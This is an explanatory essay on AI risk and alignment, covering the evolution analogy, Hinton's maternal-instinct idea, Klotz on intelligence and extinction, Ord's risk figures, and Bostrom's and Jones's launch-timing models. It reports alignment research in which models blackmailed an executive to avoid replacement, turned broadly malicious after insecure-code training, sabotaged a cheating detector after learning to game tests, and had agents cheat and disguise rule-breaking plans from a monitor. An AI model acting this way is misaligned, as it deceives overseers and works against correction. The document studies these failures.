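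On a small scale, a machine has already departed from the aim its makers intended. Thorstad describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to seek the keys for their own sake, and when the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Pope also thinks the comparison between evolution and training is wrong about aims. Evolution changed genes, which set up a brain that then learned for itself, so it never adjusted anybody's desires directly. AI training repeatedly changes the connections that produce the system's behaviour, in response to what the system just did. In Pope's view, this makes it more like the learning that goes on during one person's life. To repeat what happened with humans, a developer would have to build a separate learner inside the system, leave human aims out of its goals, give it vastly more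 computation than the training itself, and let it run unsupervised.

Pope is right that training gives developers much finer control than evolution had, but the researchers trained the key collector by this same direct method. Training controls what a system does in the situations that come up in training, and the worry is about situations that don't. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* also objects that we do not usually throw out a historical example just because we understand why it happened. That seems fair, but one example can only show that a failure of this kind is possible, not that it is likely.

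Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution did not fail, because humans are a great success by its own measure. There are more than eight billion of us and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Most of the growth in human numbers came after people were clever enough to farm and practise medicine, which is when Soares's argument would lead us to expect failure.

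Population numbers may not show the trouble yet. The contraceptive pill dates from 1960, and more than half of all countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration. If women have 1.4 children on average, when 2.1 would maintain the population, each generation is a third smaller than the last. After five generations, a new generation is 13% of the original size. Hardly anyone had children in order to spread their genes. People wanted sex, company and children, and pursuing these happened to spread their genes, as evolution selected for, until contraception let people satisfy some of these wants without reproducing.

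A machine might likewise keep pursuing what its training rewarded, such as praise from users or answers that look correct, without serving the purpose its makers had in mind. How bad this would be depends on how closely the rewarded things are related to that purpose. Parents' love for their children has stayed fairly close to what evolution selected for, but collecting keys is no use to someone who wants the chests open.

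### What machines pick up from human writing

Apes had no way to learn what evolution was selecting for, but developers can start by training a model on human writing, which describes in detail what people want and think right. That writing also describes fraud, cruelty and revenge. A language model might acquire the values, the vices, or only the ability to talk about both.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from Stuart Russell. It refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. Thorstad concluded that language models are much less likely than simple programs to take a badly stated goal literally.

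Evidence that a model understands morality is weaker evidence of how it would act. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which models from several companies managed email for a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both threatened to expose him in 96% of trials, and some models wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

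The models may have been protecting themselves for the reasons Omohundro gave, or they may have been continuing a kind of story common in human writing, in which a computer refuses to be switched off. LeCun blames science fiction for people's fear of AI, but models are also trained on science fiction.

Other experiments have tested the effects of training a model to do one bad thing. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for computer code and received code with security holes, without any warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious or power-hungry answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class.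 *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

The model seems to have become more like the sort of character who would deceive someone by writing bad code, and such characters in human writing tend to have other vices too. If it had only copied the surface of its examples, it would have written bad code and otherwise stayed the same. OpenAI researchers found support for this explanation in June 2025. Inside models with this problem, they identified a pattern of activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

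In November 2025 Anthropic reported that something similar can happen by accident. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, though the model still cheated.

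These results suggest that models learn from human writing which traits go together, and that later training determines which of those traits they display. Good behaviour is therefore easier to teach, because a few examples may teach a whole set of related traits, but it is also easier to spoil by mistake.

### Repairing a model's behaviour

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, covertly seeking power, and satisfying the letter of a goal instead of its purpose. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model that anyone can download. Each agent read the relevant research, proposed a training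 method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could then see what the others had tried and start again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model behaved well 60% of the time at first and 80% afterwards, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, so a method that achieved 80%, 80% and 10% would score 40%, and a method that achieved no improvement on one test would score zero.

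The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that used them or copied a stronger model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the leading method did better than the untrained model on a further test that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents worked on only one test at a time, the improvement did not generalise.

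Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven failures the researchers worked on. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

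About three quarters of the agents' methods trained the model on its own answers, usually by picking out the better ones. So the small models could already behave well and only had to do it more consistently. This fits the idea that models learn good and bad characters together from human writing.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. But in ten cases they built training data that imitated a test and tried to get it past the monitor, and in eight they disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating that went undetected.

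A final experiment came closest to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. It tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore help correct a stronger one, though the early version had already had some training of this kind.

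Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. Counting an ape's offspring would not have revealed that its descendants would invent contraception. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot correct a failure that has no test, and that some failures may appear only in more capable systems or after days of independent work. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study is therefore encouraging about the faults we can see in existing models, but it does little to address Soares's worry.

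### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can stay in charge of machines much cleverer than themselves. In August 2025 he said of companies' efforts to keep humans dominant, "That's not going to work," and he expected such machines to find ways around any control (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton would instead give machines something like a mother's instinct to look after her child. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

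If Pinker is right that a designed machine would not inherit the wish to dominate from evolution, it would not inherit maternal care either, so somebody would have to build it in. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this.

The Decoder reports that LeCun thought the proposal was a simplified version of one of his own. He wants to build AI systems that can act only to achieve goals their designers have fixed, within fixed limits. Some limits would be broad, such as empathy and obedience to humans, and others very specific, such as not swinging a robot arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compares these limits to animal instincts. The specific rules are easier to write, because a rule about empathy needs a definition of empathy, and a machine that satisfied the definition might still not do what its designers intended, as the key collector did not.

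The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that a mother's care depends on hormones and other bodily processes that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and might not keep doing so if its incentives changed. The second objection matters more. If a machine reliably protected people, its lack of feelings would do them no harm, but a machine that protected people only because it had been rewarded for doing so might stop when something else was rewarded more.

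Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly by comparing AI to a mother and people to her baby, and she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A mother decides what her baby eats and where it sleeps, and she overrules it for its own good. She also expects it to grow up, but Hinton's comparison gives no reason to think that people would ever catch up with the machines.

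## Has general intelligence made the human species safer?

Hinton and LeCun assume that a powerful machine would be safe if it had the right aims or limits. Klotz thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, so that even a machine that shared our aims would be dangerous.

General intelligence has plainly made individual people safer. Klotz puts the typical lifespan at roughly 30 years before farming and over 70 today. But a trait can help individuals and still shorten the life of their species, and he judges general intelligence by how long a species lasts. His argument, published in August 2026, runs as follows:

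1. The forms of life that have lasted longest do without general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.
2. Mass extinctions did not spare clever animals.
3. Among living mammals, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction.
4. Humans alone have created threats to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and they did so within about 10,000 years of inventing farming.
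5. These threats come from being able to change the world in ways that nobody can fully predict. Any general intelligence would have that ability, so even a well-aligned machine would inherit the liability.

Klotz says the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, and that people who want to build it into machines should have to show that the risks are manageable. He does not claim to have proved that general intelligence is harmful.

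### Crabs and people

Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, and none of the four alive today is close to 450 million years old. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, so we should compare it with other single species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil evidence that a typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. Humans have lasted about 300,000 years so far, which is not short for a species that still exists.

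Comparing lineages doesn't support Klotz's argument either. All known life descends from the same early microbes, so the line that led to people is as old as the one that led to horseshoe crabs. The crabs are unusual because their bodies have changed so little.

The long-lived unintelligent lineages are also a biased sample. More than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of those lacked general intelligence too. Klotz admits this bias, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long and no generally intelligent one has. We should expect this whether or not intelligence is dangerous, because unintelligent life has had billions of years and countless attempts to produce a few long-lived lineages, while the only species we know to have general intelligence appeared less than a million years ago.

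Neandertals and some other extinct hominins may have had general intelligence. If so, it did not save them, but nothing suggests that they destroyed themselves. Modern humans probably helped to displace some of them. Their fate is therefore better evidence for Russell's gorilla problem, in which a more capable rival takes over, than for Klotz's claim that intelligence undermines those who have it.

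People now threaten horseshoe crabs too. They catch the crabs for bait and for their blood, which drug companies use to test vaccines for contamination. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the American species as vulnerable and one Asian species as endangered.

### Do clever animals die out sooner?

The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. Klotz points out that the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Fossil skulls support his account of the crisis itself. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues found that the mammals that spread afterwards had smaller brains for their size than their predecessors, because their bodies had grown faster than their brains. Relative brain size increased about ten million years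 later, in groups that included the first horses and whales. Many of the smaller-brained groups then died out, so brains may have mattered more once life had recovered and competition had increased.

Birds might be an exception to Klotz's rule. Torres, Norell and Clarke (2021) suggest in *Bird neurocranial and body mass evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* that changes related to brain shape and size helped the ancestors of living birds survive when all other dinosaurs died. The idea is far from settled, because it draws on one newly discovered skull of *Ichthyornis*, an extinct relative of living birds (University of Texas at Austin, *Bird Brains Left Other Dinosaurs Behind*, 2021).

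Klotz's evidence on living mammals comes from *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016), which compared 474 species to test whether a brain that is large for the animal's body makes extinction more likely. It did so indirectly, because larger-brained species had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and slow breeders were in more danger. Only primates also showed a direct link between brain size and risk.

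The result is sound, but it applies to a world full of people. Humans hunt or otherwise exploit 228 of the 474 species, and species that breed slowly cannot reproduce as fast as hunters kill them. The analysis found no significant effect among the 40 species threatened mainly by habitat loss, though that is a small sample. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues say that large brains have become a burden "at present", after millions of years in which natural selection favoured them.

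Studies of earlier extinctions point the other way:

| Study | Animals | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* | 50 mammals that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, and 291 living ones | Survivors had larger brains for their size, by 14% to 83% depending on how the analysis allowed for kinship |
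| Eric Abelson's study, in the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* | 224 carnivores over 40 million years | Larger-brained species were much less likely to die out, except among the biggest animals |

Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports Abelson's earlier finding that large-brained mammals are more often endangered today. He thinks people have changed what makes a species likely to die out. A clever weasel can find new prey when its old prey disappears, but that kind of cleverness helps little when a river is poisoned.

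None of this tests general intelligence, because no animal before humans could have known that an asteroid was coming. Klotz argues that abstract reasoning gives no advantage when the environment collapses. That seems wrong, because people used general intelligence to acquire several of the traits he lists as helpful. They live on every continent, eat almost anything, store food and dig shelters. *Extinction of the human species* says that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments, or leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Klotz could fairly answer that people are large animals that breed slowly, and that most of them now depend on farms that would fail if dust blocked the sunlight.

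### Threats of our own making

Klotz's claim that only general intelligence endangers its owner is too strong. Ratzke (2018) describes "ecological suicide" in bacteria, which can change the acidity of their surroundings so much that the whole population dies. This happened more readily in denser populations, and antibiotics could rescue the bacteria by slowing their growth. These were laboratory populations, not entire species, but some geologists think cyanobacteria, one of Klotz's examples of a safe strategy, did something similar to the whole planet more than two billion years ago. The oxygen they released may have destroyed the methane that kept Earth warm, freezing the planet nearly to the equator, though the cyanobacteria survived, perhaps narrowly.

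Humans are still unusual in how quickly they created so many dangers, and in being able to use some of them deliberately. Klotz attributes this to general intelligence because every major ability it provides can also do harm. For example, people can use their knowledge of genes to cure a disease or create one.

General intelligence also allows a species to notice the harm it is doing and agree to stop. In the late 1920s chemists developed a family of gases for refrigerators that seemed safe. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Bacteria in a flask cannot measure its acidity and agree to stop producing acid. Still, Klotz thinks people create such risks faster than they learn to control them. People had decades to discover the threat to the ozone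 layer, but they might have only weeks to discover an engineered virus.

This weakens his inference about machines but doesn't quite defeat it. A well-aligned machine could still cause a disaster with a technology it did not fully understand, but it would also foresee disasters better than people do. Whether accidents became more or less common would depend on whether its power or its foresight grew faster. The human record is a single unfinished case, so it can't establish a general rule.

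Klotz's conclusion is more convincing for a world with many machines. People built nuclear arsenals because they feared one another, not because they failed to predict what the bombs would do. If each of several rival governments had a machine aligned with it, the rivalry would be at least as dangerous as before.

### How dangerous nature has been

To judge whether intelligence has made the species safer, we need to know how much danger it faced before it had modern technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated this from the length of time that people have already survived. If the chance of extinction in any year is μ, the chance of surviving T years is

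(1 − μ)^T

They took T to be 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of the species.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 82% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule out a yearly extinction risk as high as 1 in 14,000, because people would almost certainly not have survived until now. They consider a risk above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. These bounds are based on the chance of surviving given a particular risk, which is not the same as the chance that the risk was that high. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

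One objection is that nobody could look back on a history in which humans died out. Shulman and Bostrom made a similar point about the evolution of intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction had been very likely each year, the few species that survived long enough to do science would mostly be those that developed it unusually fast. Suppose that science takes a million years on average to develop, and that species usually die out after a thousand. The few that developed science would then look back on about a thousand years of history, not our 200,000. In the simplest model, where the ability to do science arrives in a single lucky step, accounting for this effect raised the bounds by less than a factor of two. The effect is larger in models where science needs several steps or becomes more likely over time. The reply fails if science could hardly ever have developed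 much sooner than it did, but they find that implausible because some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools 100,000 years before these became widespread.

The bounds do not show that intelligence protected early humans. Estimates for mammals are as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 550,000 for a typical species. Early humans may have faced a higher or lower risk. The bounds also apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, so they do not cover nuclear weapons or AI.

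### How dangerous people have become

Toby Ord, one of the three researchers, estimated the risk from the newer dangers in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His figures cover any existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
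| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with the wrong aims | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |

By these numbers, the human-made risk this century is more than 1,600 times the natural risk. AI accounts for more than half of the total, but without it the human-made risk would still be about 1 in 15.

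The two totals rest on very different evidence. The total for natural risks is supported by 200,000 years of human survival and is consistent with the strictest bound, about 1 in 8,700 per century. The total for human-made risks is the judgement of one well-informed person, who warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Others disagree by more than that. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

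Still, the estimate of total human-made risk would have to be more than a thousand times too high for the true figure to be as low as the natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that even a small chance of extinction from nuclear war would exceed their bounds on natural risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end the species, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest bound for natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, but they would have to be much lower to bring the risk below that bound.

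### What no other species has done

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against the disease, and health workers found each outbreak and vaccinated everyone around it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and humans are the only species that has deliberately eradicated a disease.

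Smallpox was never likely to kill everyone, so eradicating it saved a great many people but did little for the survival of the species. Eradication also left behind some knowledge that could do harm. In 1978 a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working in a building where researchers were studying the virus. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus thought to be extinct, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company.

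Asteroid deflection is closer to the kind of rescue that Klotz's critics have in mind. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed DART, a spacecraft weighing about 580 kilograms, into the asteroid Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide, orbits a larger asteroid and was no threat to Earth. Its orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes, and NASA had said it would count the test as a success if that changed by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened the orbit by 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, which made the total push about 3.6 times that of the impact alone.

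The change in speed was still only about 2.7 millimetres a second. On a simple straight-line estimate, the same push given to an asteroid ten years before it was due to hit Earth would move it about 850 kilometres off course, and Earth's radius is nearly 6,400 kilometres. Deflecting an asteroid the size of Dimorphos might therefore need several spacecraft or several decades' notice. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide, which would make it some 300,000 times as heavy as Dimorphos.

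Klotz says the most compelling objection to his argument is that intelligence can prevent extinction, but he considers this speculative because no species has yet prevented its own. DART makes it less speculative, but does not yet change the balance between the risks intelligence removes and those it creates. Ord estimated the risk from asteroids this century at one in a million, and the risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand.

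The balance could change if the present danger is temporary. Suppose that a species gets through its dangerous period with probability p, and that its technology then divides the yearly risk of extinction by k. Its average lifespan is longer than it would have been without general intelligence if

p × k > 1

Ord's figure of 1 in 6 makes p, the chance of getting through, 5/6. Technology then has to reduce the natural risk by only a sixth or so for intelligence to have made the species safer overall. If people had just one chance in ten of getting through, technology would have to make them more than ten times as safe afterwards. Klotz would be right if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, because the species would then last only about 600 more years on average.

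The Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and a species without technology, such as the horseshoe crab, will die out because it cannot leave.

### The silent sky

Klotz also suggests looking for evidence in space. The galaxy contains billions of planets that might support life, yet nobody has detected a civilisation beyond Earth. In 1998 Robin Hanson proposed that there must be a "Great Filter", at least one extremely unlikely step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads among the stars. If that step is behind us, intelligence is rare and we have been lucky, but if it is ahead, civilisations like ours usually end before they spread. Klotz thinks that general intelligence might itself be the filter, though he calls this speculative.

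The silence fits both explanations equally well, that intelligence is rare or that it soon destroys itself. Suppose someone starts with hypothetical estimates of a 60% chance that intelligence is very rare, a 10% chance that it is common but soon destroys itself, and a 30% chance that it is common and spreads visibly. The silent sky rules out only the third possibility, so the first two rise proportionally to about 86% and 14%. She should be slightly more worried about self-destruction than before, but her answer depends almost entirely on her initial estimates.

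Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence that many observers exist, will be much more worried. Katja Grace pointed out in 2010 that there are far more observers at our stage if civilisations are common and then vanish than if they are rare. But the same assumption led to a bet of ten billion dollars against one cent on the ease of evolving intelligence, and anyone who found that bet unreasonable has reason to doubt this argument too.

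The silence may not need explaining. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord combined the full range of scientific uncertainty about each step towards a civilisation, instead of multiplying single best guesses. Without assuming a filter ahead of us, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and even in the observable universe. Astronomers have also searched only a tiny share of possible radio signals, which Jason Wright and colleagues compared in 2018 to a hot tub of water out of all the world's oceans.

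AI is a particularly poor candidate for a filter ahead of us. Unlike a virus, machines that killed off the civilisation that made them could go on building things. If they gathered energy and materials among the stars, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of machines with almost any goal, we should be as likely to see them as to see their makers.

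## How could an artificial successor save humanity?

Most people who hope that artificial minds will save humanity mean that AI would remove some other danger and humans would go on living. A few mean that humans could disappear without great loss, because machines would carry on whatever was worth keeping about them.

### Removing other dangers

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that a superintelligence with the right aims could speed up medicine until doctors could cure every disease and reverse ageing, warn governments about the likely consequences of their decisions, help them avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. A cure for cancer would save about ten million people a year but hardly change the risk of extinction. By Toby Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics account for more than a third of the existential risk this century that does not come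 from AI, so defending against them would matter most for the survival of the species.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the best-known version of the medical case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argued that about one major discovery a year drives much of that progress, and that a larger number of capable minds would make such discoveries sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The limit here was the number of people who knew enough to make the connection. Amodei accepted that experiments and clinical trials would still take time. His company sells AI, and his essay describes what could happen if everything went right.

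Bostrom thinks systems that fall just short of human-level general intelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach billions of people.

The results so far are promising but early. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose the protein to attack and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. Only 71 patients took part, so the drug still needs a much larger trial. Two months later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI had generated more than 36 million possible antibiotics. Two that they picked worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against the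 hospital infection MRSA.

Defence against an engineered virus depends mostly on speed. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all the delay, so a machine that only designed vaccines faster would have saved very little time. AI could help more by spotting an outbreak early or predicting which vaccines would fail.

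The same tools also help attackers. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. After a patch, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is a small example of people using AI to find and mostly fix a weakness that AI had created.

The number of images people can examine limits asteroid detection. When the Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first pictures in June 2025, its software had found 2,104 previously unknown asteroids in about ten hours of observations. Deflecting one would still take spacecraft and years of notice. AI has improved weather forecasts even more clearly. *Save 2050* (2026) reports that machine-learning models now beat traditional physics-based ones at medium-range global forecasts, at negligible running cost. Better forecasts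 save lives in storms and floods, but slowing climate change also requires people to agree on who pays for new energy systems and to build them.

Few people are expert at forecasting human events, and they work slowly. According to *Save 2050*, AI forecasting systems consistently beat the public in open tournaments and roughly match active human forecasters, though teams of top professionals are still ahead. A good AI forecast costs about a dollar, so a government could ask thousands of questions about a single decision. *Save 2050* proposes a worldwide prediction system, so its claims may be optimistic. Tournaments also test forecasters on questions that are answered soon, and nobody has a track record of forecasting catastrophes that have never happened.

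Machines might also help rival states trust each other. An inspector who visits a secret weapons site cannot forget what she saw, so governments refuse to let her in. An AI inspector could report only whether the site broke a treaty and then delete everything else. No treaty works this way yet, and each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the AI.

Even if AI removed every other danger, people would be safer this century only if AI's own risk were lower than the risk it removed. Ord's separate estimates for the other dangers add up to about 9%, while subtracting AI from his rounded total of 1 in 6 leaves 1 in 15. He put the risk from AI at 10%, which is higher than either figure.

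### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones took a different approach in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asking how much risk greater wealth could justify. He imagined an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for T years and then switch it off. In the simplest version, society chooses T to make this as large as possible:

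e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) measures how good life is at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The first factor is the chance that people are still alive after T years, and the second is how well off they are by then. The best time to stop is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put it at about 6 for Americans today, based on how much people pay to reduce their risk of death. The right side is 10. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra goods, so society should stop when the 6 has risen to 10.

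How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ, and commonly use values from 1 to 3.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half as much | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | a quarter as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
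| 3 | an eighth as much | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If γ is 1, each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, so there is no limit to what wealth can add, and people should accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wealth can add only a limited amount. On the scale where life today scores 6, unlimited consumption would score only 7, so even infinite wealth overnight would justify a risk of no more than 1 in 7.

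Jones's later calculations, as Bostrom summarises them, allow a much greater total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. This is because a tenth healthy decade might add nearly as much to a person's life as the ninth, whereas a tenth car adds very little to a rich person's life.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that society can switch the successor off after four and a half years, keep everything it has gained, and face no further danger. Nobody could switch off a successor that had already taken control, and after a shutdown other people would still know how to build it.

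### When to launch

Bostrom starts from the fact that everyone alive will die anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Without it she will probably live for a few months. The operation may kill her or let her live for many years.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

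(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56 even at a 96% risk that everyone would die immediately. Bostrom points out, however, that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and his later models give less weight to years in the distant future.

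The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's models include many refinements, but without them the rule is roughly to wait as long as

r × p > m × (1 − p)

- p is the present chance that a launch would kill everyone.
- r is the share by which safety research reduces p each year.
- m is the chance of dying during a year's wait.

Waiting another year is the better choice as long as the risk that a year of research removes is greater than the chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. Launching becomes the better choice when p, the probability that a launch ends in catastrophe, falls to m / (r + m), where m is the annual chance of dying and r is the fraction of the launch risk that a year of research removes.

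Bostrom's 40-year average makes m 2.5%. If p starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years, until p reaches 20%. If p falls by two thirds a year, about three years are enough. If it falls by only a hundredth a year, waiting is not worth it. This matches his finding that an early launch is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. He expects research to go fastest just after human-level systems exist, when people can study them directly, so he recommends developing them quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

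The result depends heavily on m, and Bostrom's value seems too high for a short wait. He reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. This is less than a third of his value of m, because most people are young and will not die for decades. For someone who cares only about the survival of the species, m is lower still, at about 0.09% a year based on Ord's 9% for dangers other than AI.

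| What counts | m | Launch when p falls to (if r is 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, by Bostrom's average | 2.5% | 20% |
| Lives of existing people, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 7% |
| Survival of the species | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the right answer for them is probably somewhere between the first two rows. That is still very far from the right answer for the species. Damon Binder used similar reasoning about the species in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. The rule above also gives that result if safety research is slow, since an r of 2% puts the threshold at about 4%. Binder also noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept greater risks, so spreading safety techniques might just encourage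 them to launch sooner.

In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but left this out because of length. His earlier work suggests that the analysis would favour even a very long delay if it reduced the risk. In 2003 he calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years to someone who counts future generations equally.

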